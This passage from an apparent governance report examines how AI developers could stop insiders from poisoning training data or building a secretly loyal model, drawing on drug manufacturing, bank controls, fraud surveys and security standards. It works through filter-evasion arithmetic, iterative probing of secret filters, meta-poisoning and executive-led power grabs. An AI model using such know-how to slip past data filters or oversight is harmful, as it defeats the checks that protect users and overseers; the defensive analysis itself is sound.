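A quality unit exists to catch such problems. US rules require it to approve the laboratory's test procedures, and they require an investigation when a result is out of specification. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive who had managed research information, brought the civil case and received about $48.6 million of the settlement. As in the ACFE's fraud cases, a tip revealed problems that the formal controls had missed.

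The Ranbaxy case shows a limit of any internal unit. Such a unit can stop a production manager who wants to ship a bad batch, because the company's leaders have reasons to back the unit. It offers much less protection when the leaders want the batch shipped, or when they have let a culture of falsifying records develop. Similarly, an AI company's release authority would be a poor defence against a chief executive who wants a model secretly loyal to himself if her job depends on him.

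### Where the comparison breaks

A tablet has a written specification with numerical limits, and a laboratory can measure whether the tablet meets them. No comparable specification exists for a model's goals. People disagree about what a model specification should contain, and a secretly loyal model might pass every test based on it. A quality unit that relied only on test results would therefore reject too few models.

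For some drugs, tests of the finished product can easily miss contamination. Suppose one vial in every thousand from a sterile drug batch is contaminated. A laboratory that tests 20 vials has about a 2% chance of finding a bad one, and it can't test them all because testing uses them up. US rules therefore require manufacturers to test each batch and also to validate the sterilization process, which means showing that it works reliably. A unit that judges AI models can similarly refuse any model whose data, settings and checkpoints it cannot trace, however good the test results are. People can agree that a record is missing even if they disagree about what the model's goals should be.

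Drug manufacturers can also compare each batch with many earlier ones. They set limits partly from the results of those batches and review each drug's records at least once a year, so an odd result is easier to notice. A new pretrained model has few predecessors, and most of them differ from it in size, data and method. The comparison with drug batches works better for post-training, where a company may update the same pretrained model many times and reuse most of the data. A reviewer could compare the medicine-question update with earlier ones and ask why one behaviour changed more than usual.

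The most serious difference is how much output a refusal affects. A manufacturer that makes 200 batches of a drug a year loses 0.5% of its output by destroying one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days, or about three a year. Refusing one of them could hold up almost a third of a year's releases while competitors carry on. The person who refuses a model release is therefore bound to face more pressure than a Qualified Person does, and may need stronger protections.

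Refusing early wastes less work. A drug maker rejects a bad ingredient before mixing because nobody can take it out of the tablets afterwards. Likewise, nobody can take the effects of poisoned examples out of a model once training has spread them across the weights. Rejecting a fine-tuning dataset loses a few days of work. Rejecting a fine-tuned model usually means going back to an approved checkpoint and repeating the last stage, much as a manufacturer reprocesses a batch, and rejecting a finished pretrained model could waste months. A developer should therefore let its quality unit hold back datasets and configurations before a run, rather than count on it to refuse the model at the end.

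Drug makers also face a regulator. Shipping a batch that failed its specification is illegal, and inspectors can examine the records behind it, so the person who refuses release is telling her managers what the law already requires. An AI developer mostly sets its own release rules, and if they give executives the final decision, an executive who overrules the reviewers hasn't broken them. A refusal therefore has less force, but the company can still adopt the parts of drug practice that don't depend on a regulator. It can put the power to refuse in writing, give it to someone with no responsibility for training, and make her sign for each model by name.

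### Who can refuse at an AI developer

The bodies closest to a quality unit are the groups that review a model before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave this job to a Safety Advisory Group of employees, which recommended whether the safeguards were sufficient. The chief executive, or someone he designated, made the final decision, though the board's Safety and Security Committee could review it and the board could reverse it. In 2024 OpenAI had also announced that this committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Because the advisory group could only recommend, the power to refuse lay with the board, which is further from the daily work and depends on others to report problems to it.

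Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, required both the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a release. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. This is closer to two-party control, since the officer could withhold approval. But the officer from October 2024 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Under the European Medicines Agency's reading of independence, the person making the final decision should have no production responsibilities, and a chief science officer would probably fail that test. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, though.

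Companies revise these documents often, so anyone judging a developer should ask who can overrule whom under the current version and who sits on any committee that makes the decision. Senior researchers on such a committee may know the model well, but they are also judging work they directed.

Internal auditors are staff or contractors who check whether a company's controls work and report directly to the board. Banks and listed companies have long had them. Gomez and colleagues, building on earlier work by the researcher Jonas Schuett, describe how a frontier AI developer could use them too. Their proposal includes release gates and override controls in the audit's scope, so auditors could find out whether the people who approve or refuse individual models are being ignored, though they would not make those decisions themselves. It also suggests an unscheduled review if the company deploys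 a model without a required safety sign-off.

If audits are annual and a model is released every 110 days, two or three models could go out before anyone noticed that the release authority had become a formality. Gomez and colleagues describe faster reviews that take six to eight weeks, but these give more limited assurance and take up the time of staff who may already be dealing with an incident. Audits are therefore better at showing that a control has failed than at preventing the next release.

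The proposal also considers whether employees or an outside firm should do the auditing. Employees can work inside the company's security perimeter, but outsiders may feel that the company is auditing itself. An outside firm looks more independent, but it has to receive sensitive information and may also want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in specialists. Auditors from the safety team would need a cooling-off period before examining controls they helped to design. This is a dynamic rule, like the one for data approvers.

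How useful an audit is depends on what the auditors can see. Auditors who see only policies can tell whether a rule exists. They need interviews and incident records to find out whether staff follow it, and logs and technical records to test whether the system enforces it. When METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models carrying out sabotage, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence directly. That may be a reasonable compromise for security, but an auditor looking for a dishonest insider needs records that the insider couldn't have written.

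Such audits are not yet common. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent assurance at frontier developers covered governance and company-wide controls, rather than particular model capabilities and security certificates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may change this. Its eighth commitment requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they handle systemic risk, and the results must reach the board or an equivalent body, though signatories can choose how to organise the work.

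A developer could copy the rule about replacing a Qualified Person without waiting for a law. Management could still remove or reassign the release authority, or release a model over her objection, but it would have to tell the board and the auditors immediately and give the reason in writing.

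## Limiting what each team knows

The role matrix and the power to refuse a release both limit what people may do. A developer can also limit what people know. Companies often enforce the two limits with the same access system, but having one does not guarantee the other.

An engineer who helped write a data filter could describe it to someone working for a foreign intelligence service without breaking any rule in the role matrix, because she edits no data and approves nothing. On the earlier estimates, an outsider who cannot see a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text has to try about 190 million web pages to place 250 documents. If her description lets him write text that always passes, he needs only about 190,000. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional attack of this kind, in which Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials, work out how the filters behave and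 flood public code repositories with material that gets through.

Knowledge is also harder to take back than a permission. An administrator can cancel the engineer's access on the day she moves to the data team, but what she knows about the filter stays useful until somebody changes it. The role matrix does not cover this problem. A data approver signs every filter update, and under a dynamic rule the same person may propose data for a different model a month later. Her permissions never conflict, but she has read the filter that will screen her examples. The company should therefore choose a small, fixed group to approve filter changes, and keep them and former filter authors away from any data that the same version of the filter will screen.

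### What a divided filter takes from an attacker

Banerjee and Aarne propose splitting the filters between teams so that each insider knows only part of them. Suppose a filter has three stages and each independently catches 90% of poisoned documents. The table shows how many documents an insider would have to submit to get 250 through, depending on how many stages she knows well enough to evade.

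| Stages she can evade | Chance that a document passes | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 250,000 |
| One | 1% | 25,000 |
| Two | 10% | 2,500 |
| All three | 100% | 250 |

If one team handled all three stages, any member would need only 250 poisoned documents, whereas a member of one of three separate teams would need 25,000. That many would be impossible to hide in a fine-tuning dataset of 24,500 examples, but would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining dataset.

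The calculation assumes that the stages fail independently, which separate teams cannot easily check. Suppose all three stages use the same AI model to judge text, and the same 2% of poisoned documents always get past it. The whole filter then lets through about 2% of poisoned documents instead of 0.1%, while each team still measures a 90% catch rate and thinks its stage is working as planned. To find the problem, someone has to run the same samples through all three stages and compare the results. That person needs to see each stage's verdicts but not how it reaches them, so a company can run this check without giving one person all the details.

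An insider may not need to understand the filter if she can experiment with it. Curators have a good reason to run drafts through it, since it sometimes rejects useful data. If the filter passes 0.1% of poisoned documents, someone who tries 1,000 variations will get one through on average, and can then copy whatever made it pass. Banerjee and Aarne want the filters kept secret to stop attackers from refining their data against them. The developer should therefore log trial runs, limit how many each curator gets, and question anyone who keeps submitting documents that the filter rejects.

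Secrecy does not stop a member of a filter team from sabotaging her own stage. Banerjee and Aarne describe a "meta poisoning attack", in which the attacker corrupts the filter's training data instead of the model's. This is easier in a closed team because fewer people can see its work, so divided teams still need outside approval and planted samples.

The case for secrecy is stronger for detection methods than for most things a developer knows. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies could protect the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are compact enough to pass on in conversation. Experts in the study rated human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at all five capability levels it defines, so technical security alone is not enough. Its central principle is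 compartmentalization, with fewer people holding complete knowledge at each higher security level. The study is about theft, but stealing a detection method also helps with tampering, because the thief learns what the filter will miss.

According to the same study, protecting know-how disrupts daily work more than protecting weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers. The study's first two levels of protection require little beyond good industry practice, but the top two could include isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Under the study's framework, a company can protect its weights at a high level and its know-how at a lower one. A developer can also set different levels for different kinds of know-how, protecting its detection methods more strictly than its general training techniques.

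### What it takes from reviewers

A reviewer often recognises a suspicious dataset only because she knows what usually goes into one. A patient insider might spread 90 poisoned examples over ten updates, nine in each, while each update's approver reads 100 of its 1,500 new examples. Together the ten approvers will see about six of the poisoned examples, but each has only about a 12% chance of seeing two or more, and one odd example looks like a mistake. Someone may notice that the six came from the same contributor if the approvers can read each other's notes, but probably nobody will if each knows only her own update.

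Psychologists have studied a similar problem in "hidden profile" experiments, in which a small group chooses between options, such as job candidates. Each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that only she has. The facts are divided so that the best option looks inferior to each member and stands out only when the group combines what it knows. In comparison groups, every member gets all the facts. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, a 2012 review by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, combined 65 such studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. They spent most of their discussion on facts everybody already had, and did better when they brought up more of the facts only one member knew.

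The experimenters designed these tasks so that nobody could succeed alone, which makes the effect larger than it would be in most real reviews. But group members were free to tell each other everything, unlike staff at a compartmentalized company. Tampering deliberately spread over several datasets is also close to the case the experiments were built to test. The result is a reason to give reviewers written records from other teams instead of relying on meetings to bring out the relevant facts.

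Secrecy can also work as intended and still slow later work on whatever is kept secret. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. The orders stopped examination of the applications and barred inventors from disclosing their inventions or filing abroad. The government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross studied the effects in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, a 2019 working paper. The orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but affected firms moved their patenting away from the fields concerned, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also held back commercial use of the inventions and later work that built on them. These barriers were between firms and the public, not between teams in one firm,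 so the size of the effect does not carry over. Still, a developer that hides its detection methods should expect researchers elsewhere in the company to do less work on improving them, which is one way divided teams could end up with worse filters.

### What it does to people who might report wrongdoing

Compartmentalization can also make an accomplice easier to find. In the earlier example, an insider who asked one approver after another found an accomplice about 6% of the time when each had a 30% chance of reporting her. Approvers who know little about other teams' work may not recognise that an unusual request is wrong. If that lowered the chance of a report to 10%, she would succeed about 15% of the time. The 10% is invented, but compartmentalization seems likely to reduce reporting. "You aren't cleared to know the reason" is a normal answer in a secretive company, so a dishonest colleague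 can use it too. An employee may also fear that reporting her suspicions would itself break the secrecy rules.

The danger is greatest when the threat comes from a company's own leaders. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them. Companies may never release some of these systems, because a company that uses its best model to speed up its own research has a reason to keep it from competitors. They warn that a company could gain power this way without outsiders noticing, and could gradually or abruptly disrupt democratic institutions. The same concern motivates much of the work on AI-enabled coups, since a small group trying to seize power with AI benefits if few people know what its models can do or whom they serve.

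Compartments inside the company reduce that number further. A chief executive who wanted a model secretly loyal to him would need a small team to build it and an excuse for keeping everyone else out. Protection against foreign spies is a believable excuse because it is often the real reason for secrecy. Dividing the filter teams creates a smaller version of the problem, because a few researchers still see the whole pipeline.

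Someone worried mainly about foreign governments could reply that a company that shares information widely among its staff is easier to steal from, and that a hostile state with a stolen model may be more dangerous than a dishonest executive. Nobody has good estimates of either risk. But the two sides could still agree on sharing some information, because most of the facts colleagues need in order to object would be of little help in copying the model. These include the project's existence, who approved its data and which tests were run on the model.

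Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access to the most capable internal systems, based on need and perhaps on security clearance. They also want two internal bodies to oversee how the company uses these systems, and they want the company to share information about capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and government agencies before internal use begins. A developer following this advice should make sure that the tiers limit who can use a system, not who may know that it exists.

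### A strict design: enclaves and sensitivity levels

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues shows what strict limits would look like. The company's most sensitive network has no connection to the outside world. This network contains Weight Enclaves, closed sections that hold the weights of the most capable models and the systems that need direct access to those weights, including systems for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings). Other work takes place outside the enclaves, such as AI-written experiments, which run on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

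Each enclave is in a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. The draft lets the company set the limit. At one megabyte per second, copying out a model with 5 trillion one-byte weights would take about 58 days, even if nobody noticed the attempt. This works only because the weights are much larger than anything the enclave normally sends out. It does not prevent poisoning, since 250 documents total less than two megabytes and enter the enclave rather than leave it.

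The rules differ a great deal in which danger they address.

| Rule in the SL5 draft | Protects against theft | Protects against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No outside network connections | Yes | Only by people outside the company |
| Limit on data leaving an enclave | Yes | No |
| Rooms and equipment racks shielded against radio emissions | Yes | No |
| Encrypted links between buildings | Yes | Yes, if someone alters data on the way |
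| Only tested and signed code in an enclave | Yes | Yes for code, but not for training data |
| Separate staging area and screening for outside data | No | Yes, for data from outside |
| Two people present in secure rooms | Yes | Only if the second person understands the work |
| Vetting and monitoring by sensitivity level | Yes | Yes, if the level reflects access to data |

A company could therefore spend heavily on the design and do little to stop a curator from poisoning fine-tuning data. The draft addresses this difference in one place, where it says that the building standards a company needs depend on whether it is worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage and the theft of research ideas.

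The last row of the table concerns people. The draft gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from level 1 for ordinary corporate access to level 5 for custodians of the model weights. Everyone completes a background disclosure modelled on the form for US government clearances, and levels 4 and 5 add interviews with the employee and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Obligations also increase with level. Level 3 staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, level 4 staff must give notice of travel, and level 5 staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Only level 5 staff may enter the secure rooms without an escort.

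The levels depend on access to the most capable models and to security-critical infrastructure. Someone who writes fine-tuning examples may have neither and could end up at a low level, even though she is better placed than a custodian of the weights to give a model a secret loyalty. A developer should base people's levels on what they could change as well as what they could steal. Even a high level should not entitle anyone to know everything, because it shows how thoroughly the developer has checked a person, not what she needs to know for her job.

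Some protections against theft make tampering harder to find. In the SL5 design, anyone checking the weights for backdoors must work inside an enclave that bans interactive coding and unsigned programs. An investigator who notices something strange and wants to try twenty small analyses may wait days for each. The company could prepare a broad set of signed analysis tools in advance and give urgent investigations priority when they need a new tool.

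### Deciding what to share

The British *Government Security Classifications Policy* is a sensible starting point. It tells officials to distribute information according to "a genuine need-to-know, balanced with the need-to-share", and to protect it in proportion to the harm its exposure would do and to the capability and intent of whoever is likely to seek it. A developer can apply this to training by separating records of what people did from information that reveals what a check looks for. Everyone who works on the models should be able to see the records, but only a few people should know the details of the checks.

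| Information | Who can read it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data records: source, contributor, date, hash | Everyone who works on models | A colleague may spot a false source, or a file under her name that she never submitted |
| Approvals, objections and reviewers' notes | Everyone who works on models | Small oddities can add up, and an approver who signs everything within a minute stands out |
| Run logs: who started what, when, and from which checkpoint | Everyone who works on models | Anyone can notice a job or a restart that nobody planned |
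| Filter rules, thresholds and detector weights | The team for that stage and a reviewer outside it | Someone who knows them can write data that passes |
| Planted samples and the questions in release tests | The people who choose them | Someone who knows them can pass the test without deserving to |

Open records carry two risks. A dishonest curator can study the notes to learn what reviewers tend to notice, and run settings may contain techniques that a competitor would want. The developer can reduce the second risk by showing most staff only a hash of the settings, which lets them check that a run loaded the approved settings without being able to read them. Datasets fall between the two groups because they may contain private or commercially valuable material, but approvers and evaluators need to read them in full. For most other staff, the record of where each file came from is enough.

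Even when information is narrowly held, at least two people should understand each filter stage, so that the company does not depend on one person's memory or honesty. The company can show everyone each stage's results on the planted samples, so that people outside the team can notice a sudden drop. Each restriction should have a written reason and expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Anyone may ask to restrict a record, but nobody whose actions appear in it, including the chief executive, should be able to approve the restriction.

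## Senior researchers with access to every stage

Open records help only if someone can combine them, and that work often falls to a technical lead or senior researcher. Suppose the company's assistant starts refusing harmless questions about medicines again after an update. The cause might be a file of new examples about overdoses, a reward that favours caution, or a run configuration that repeats one file ten times. Each specialist could check her own part and find nothing wrong, because the file does no harm at its normal weight and the configuration looks ordinary to anyone who hasn't read the file. To find the fault, someone has to compare the data, the settings and the behaviour of several checkpoints, so the company gives wide access to whoever does this best.

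Access also builds up by accident. A researcher joins the data team and gets permission to edit datasets. Two years later she moves to training and can launch runs. She gets evaluation access while covering for an evaluator on parental leave, then becomes a lead and starts approving other people's data. Each grant was reasonable at the time, but nobody withdrew the old ones because doing so had no immediate benefit and might have broken something. After six years she can do alone the work that the role matrix divides among several people.

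In ACFE's fraud cases, people who had worked for their employer for less than a year caused a median loss of $50,000, compared with $200,000 for those with more than ten years' service. Managers' frauds lasted a median of 14 months before detection, compared with 8 months for ordinary staff. But 55% of the culprits had been there for five years or less, so the figures are no reason to think that long service makes people dishonest. Long service more likely gives a dishonest person more access and trust to exploit.

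### Five kinds of privilege

A lead's privileges go well beyond the permissions in the access system, and a measure that removes one privilege may leave the others untouched.

Direct permission to edit a dataset, launch a run or rewrite a system prompt is the easiest privilege to see. An administrator can list who has it and revoke it.

Approval rights let a lead decide which of other people's changes take effect. She could approve an accomplice's poisoned dataset without having written any of it. People who handle the model afterwards may also check the data less closely because she approved it.

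The power to grant exceptions may not appear on any access list. A lead might tell the team that an urgent fix can skip data approval, or that the evaluators can run a shorter set of tests this time. In the earlier team of four, taking data approval away from the senior researcher raised the collusion threshold from 2 to 3. If she can still waive that approval, the threshold is still 2. ACFE's examiners blamed an override of existing controls for about a fifth of frauds at every level, from ordinary staff to owners and executives.

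Saying no to a lead is riskier for a reviewer when the lead has influence over the reviewer's pay and career. The lead may write the reviewer's performance assessment, sit on the promotion panel or decide who joins the next interesting project. Even if the lead makes no threats, a reviewer who wants a promotion can see the risk of objecting.

Technical authority makes a reviewer defer to the lead because he thinks she knows better, even when he has nothing to fear from her and works in another part of the company. She usually does know better, so his deference is often sensible and therefore hard to discourage.

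### Reducing one lead's role

Suppose a post-training lead runs five projects and manages nine people, two of whom approve data. She can edit any fine-tuning dataset, approve data, launch runs, sign evaluations and waive a review when a deadline is close. The company could take six steps to reduce her role.

| Measure | Direct permission | Standing as approver | Exceptions | Influence over careers | Technical authority |
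|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad reading, narrow writing | limits | – | – | – | – |
| Rights limited to one project | limits | limits | – | – | – |
| Time-limited access | limits | limits | – | – | – |
| Approver outside her reporting line | – | – | – | limits | – |
| Rotation | limits | limits | – | partly | – |
| Compulsory leave | while away | while away | while away | – | – |

The first step removes most of her ability to change things but leaves almost all of her read access. She can still read the datasets, run logs, checkpoints and test results of all five projects, but not the filter rules or the questions in the release tests. She can propose data and launch experiments whose checkpoints the system blocks from release, but she can no longer launch release runs or sign evaluations. She can still diagnose the medicine refusals with this access. She finds the repeated file, trains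 a small copy of the model without it and sees the refusals fall. She then has to submit the fix for someone else to approve, so she can no longer repair the model herself the same evening.

Next, the company lets her propose data for only one project, so that any poisoned examples she wrote would reach one model instead of five. This works less well if projects share data. The earlier update about medicines reused 23,000 examples from a previous model, and a file she wrote for one project could spread the same way, so each reuse needs its own approval. She can still approve data for one other project, as long as none of its datasets or checkpoints trace back to her.

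Time limits on access remove permissions that nobody withdrew. If every role lapsed after 90 days unless someone outside the holder's team renewed it, a research lead who left the data team would lose the right to edit data within three months. But a lead has a plausible reason to renew most of her roles.

The fourth step concerns her two data approvers, who report to her. The company can move them to another manager or draw approvers from another group. Because her influence extends beyond her own staff, the company should also keep her off any panel that judges the pay or promotion of someone who approved or rejected her work in the past year. Managers could still ask her informally what she thinks of a colleague. An approver from another group has less to fear from her but knows less about her data, so he may defer to her expertise more than her own staff did.

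The first two of these four steps don't limit her power to grant exceptions, and the last two barely do. The company therefore has to give that power to someone outside post-training, require a written reason for each waiver, and limit each waiver to one package. Banks face the same problem with their rules on compulsory leave. In its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), the Federal Reserve tells them to document every waiver and make sure internal auditors know who received it and why.

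### Rotation and compulsory leave

Rotation means moving the lead to a different project every year or so and giving her old one to someone else. Her successor inherits her datasets, notes and unfinished runs, and has to understand them well enough to continue the work. Over time the company gains several people who can trace a fault across stages, so it depends less on any one of them.

The evidence from fraud is encouraging but weak. In ACFE's cases, organisations that rotated jobs or made people take holidays lost a median of $65,000 per fraud, compared with $128,000 at other organisations. However, all 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses, so these policies may explain little of the difference. They were also more common among employers with at least 100 staff (32%) than among smaller ones (8%).

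Rotating senior researchers between roles can cause two problems. If a researcher keeps her old permissions when she moves, she accumulates access faster than she would by staying put. A strict dynamic separation-of-duties rule would also soon bar her from approving almost anything, as it would in a small team that swaps roles. One answer is to rotate senior people between a group that proposes data and a group that approves it, with a waiting period before they review work from their old group.

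Compulsory leave is a shorter test of the same kind. The Federal Reserve expects people in sensitive positions at banks to be away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, because most internal fraud needs the offender's constant presence. An embezzler has to keep altering records and answering awkward questions, and a colleague who does her work for a fortnight may find what she was hiding. The Federal Reserve sent out the guidance after large trading losses caused by illegal activity. A similar policy of the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, covers officers as well as employees, according to BankersOnline's *What Is Required for Vacations by the FDIC?*

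While an employee is on mandatory leave, the bank must cut off her remote access, and her colleagues must not carry out instructions from her. Someone else must do her daily work, and the leave must last until all pending transactions have cleared. Small banks may rotate assignments continuously instead. The guidance also covers people who can influence transactions without making them, so it would still apply to a technical lead who had lost most of her permissions. An AI developer would also need to stop the absent person's scheduled jobs and any AI agents running under her account.

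Tampering with a model may not require constant presence. A research lead could poison a dataset before going on leave, and it would do its damage while she was away. Other kinds of tampering need continued attention. The lead may have to explain away an odd test result or steer a reviewer towards a harmless sample. She may also have to reinforce a backdoor, since further training on clean data can weaken it. An update that the team builds entirely without her is therefore useful to evaluators, who can compare its behaviour with that of updates she worked on.

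Two weeks may also be too short. If the team releases an update every four weeks, a two-week absence chosen at random has only an even chance of including the release decision. The developer should set the leave to cover one complete update, from choosing the data to approving the release, and have the stand-in make those decisions rather than leave them until the researcher returns.

### Deference that survives every other measure

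All six measures leave the lead's technical authority intact. Hospitals have a similar problem. In the interview study *Understanding determinants of infection control practices in surgery*, staff found it hard to correct senior surgeons over hygiene. Surgeons in training partly assumed that the consultant knew more, while other operating-theatre staff mainly feared offending the surgeon or provoking a bad reaction. An approver outside the lead's reporting line has less reason for that fear but may still assume that the lead knows more.

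The experiment closest to an approval decision comes from academic publishing. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how reviewers judged one manuscript under different names. *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous* describes how the team randomly assigned 313 researchers, who had agreed to review the manuscript without seeing an author's name, to versions that named only a Nobel laureate, only a little-known researcher, or nobody. Of the reviewers who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the little-known researcher's name.

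If reviewers decide independently and each recommends rejection with probability *r*, the chance that none of *n* reviewers does is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Two reviewers who see no name would both let the paper through about 27% of the time (0.52²). With the laureate's name on it, the company would need five reviewers to get the same result (0.77⁵). Adding approvers is therefore an inefficient way to make up for deference.

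The experiment doesn't show how a data approver would behave, because the reviewers were judging the quality of a manuscript with nothing planted in it, not looking for sabotage. The laureate may also have been more prominent in his field than any post-training lead is in hers. But the reviewers probably had little to fear from him, so most of the effect likely came from his reputation. The 65% figure also suggests that showing names may make approvers too harsh on junior colleagues.

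People can defer to a senior colleague without staying silent. In *Facing hierarchy*, eight trainee obstetricians took part in a simulation where their supervising doctor made a decision that endangered a mother and her baby. Some merely reported the clinical facts, and some arranged the facts to sway the supervisor without openly disagreeing. A data approver does much the same when he comments that "a few of these files have an unusual format" and then approves the package. Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, counted only direct challenges when measuring whether students would stand up to a doctor, because questions and suggestions are easier to make and easier to dismiss.

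Staff may also keep quiet because they expect nothing to change. In *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, a survey of 471 rehabilitation staff, 38% named the belief that speaking up would achieve nothing, which made it the most common barrier. Another 26% were put off because patients were there, and 25% because they could not predict how the colleague they were worried about would react. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes a simulation in which junior members were reluctant to openly challenge a team leader who made poor decisions, mostly because the patient could hear them. In the survey, people of higher rank said they would be more likely to speak up, but they were answering about an imagined situation, and their actual behaviour was not observed.

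These findings suggest a few changes to the approval system. It can hide the proposer's name until the approver has decided, while still showing whether each file came from staff, a contractor or a model. This won't always work, because colleagues recognise each other's style and projects. The approver should read the data and write down his judgement before talking to the lead, and nobody else should see his comments until he has decided. He should have to either accept or reject the package, so that he cannot hint at a problem instead of objecting to it. A rejection should also stop the package, because an approver will soon stop objecting if the lead can overrule him. Training people to speak up is less reliable, because Violato and colleagues report that such programmes have had inconsistent results.

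### When the suspect is senior

Investigators can also defer to senior researchers. Many companies run insider-threat programmes, which look for unusual behaviour by staff, such as downloading files at odd hours. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI developers strengthen theirs, but warn that executives can justify unusual access as a legitimate business need and may influence internal reviews. A technical lead has less power than an executive, but she can explain unusual access more easily because her job is to look into every stage. If the system flags each file that someone opens outside their own project, a lead might set off forty alerts a week and a junior engineer one, and analysts will learn to ignore the lead's. They may even ask her to explain what the logs mean. Banerjee has said he doesn't know how well insider-threat programmes work when the suspect is senior.

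Narrow write access makes this job easier. When a lead has no reason to change anything outside one project, the analysts can ignore most of what she reads and investigate every attempt to write elsewhere. They also need access to a technical expert whom she neither hired nor manages, and a way to report their findings to someone above her.

### The case for leaving experts alone

Technical leads have good arguments against these restrictions. They catch errors that specialists miss, as the hidden-profile experiments would suggest. Confining a company's best researcher to one stage might make the company more vulnerable to tampering, because she is the person most likely to notice a colleague's poisoned data. This is a strong argument for broad read access but a weaker one for broad write access, because she can still propose fixes for someone else to approve.

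Small expert teams are also faster. If a lead makes 40 urgent fixes a year and each waits half a working day for approval, the delays add up to 20 working days, and a large training cluster may sit idle for part of that time. Keeping a few approvers on call can shorten the wait but can't eliminate it.

The objection that worries security staff most is that people will work around the controls. A lead who is tired of waiting for approval might ask a junior colleague to submit her dataset under his name. The log would then record the wrong author, and the system might choose her to approve her own data. This is worse than letting her edit the data openly. The Federal Reserve had a similar problem in mind when it told banks not to let colleagues act on an absent employee's instructions. A developer that restricts its senior researchers should track how long approvals take and treat a rising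 wait as a security problem. It should also ask proposers to name everyone who wrote the data, and make it no slower for a lead to submit her own work than to hand it to someone else.

Sometimes nobody else at the company can judge a lead's work, perhaps because she invented the training method. An independent approver would then have to take her work on trust. The company should record the approval as one person's work and count only one person when calculating the threshold, while it trains a second expert. It can see whether that expert is ready during the lead's next compulsory leave.

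## Repeating a training run with a second team

A company can check part of a lead's work even if nobody else understands her method well enough to judge it. A team that did not train the model takes the recorded data, code, settings and starting checkpoint, runs the training again and compares the resulting weights with hers. If the weights match, the recorded steps are enough to produce the model, so it is very unlikely that someone secretly added a dataset or replaced a checkpoint. Most controls on training rely on its records, and repeating the run is a way to check them.

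### What software developers already do

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the file that users install. Reviewers can read the source code, but someone who controls the build machine could add a backdoor during compilation without the reviewers noticing. Reproducible builds make this kind of tampering detectable. Anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file, so two people can compile it on separate machines and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, at least one file contains something that the source code does not explain. Developers first had to remove many harmless differences, such as the current time, which some compilers write into the file.

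In a training run, the data, code and settings correspond to the source code, and the weights correspond to the finished file. Training is much harder to repeat, though. It can occupy thousands of chips for months, and two runs with the same data, code and settings usually produce different weights even if nobody tampers with either.

### Why two honest runs differ

Some differences come from deliberate randomness, such as in the starting weights and the order of the data. A developer can remove these by recording the seed, a number from which the program derives its random choices. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chipmaker's training software, says this takes little effort. It treats bitwise determinism, where results are identical in every bit, as a separate goal.

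Most of the rest comes from rounding. A computer stores decimals to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

Every training step contains a huge number of such sums, and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split each sum among many parallel units. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order of addition changes with the number of GPUs and with how the software divides the model among them. In some operations it also depends on the timing of parallel threads. Chips from different makers also round intermediate results differently, so the same order of addition can still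 give different answers.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list further reasons two training runs can differ. Some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Two chips can generate different random numbers from the same seed, and ordinary software may feed the data in a different order if the number of GPUs changes.

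These differences build up because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Rhyner and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-weight model on the same data in the same order on AMD and NVIDIA chips, using each maker's standard software for a 4-bit number format. The training loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, differed between the chips from the first step onward. Over 200 steps of training on web text, the median difference was 0.75% and the largest was 13%. A second team that saw such a gap could not tell whether rounding or tampering caused it.

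### Allowing a small difference

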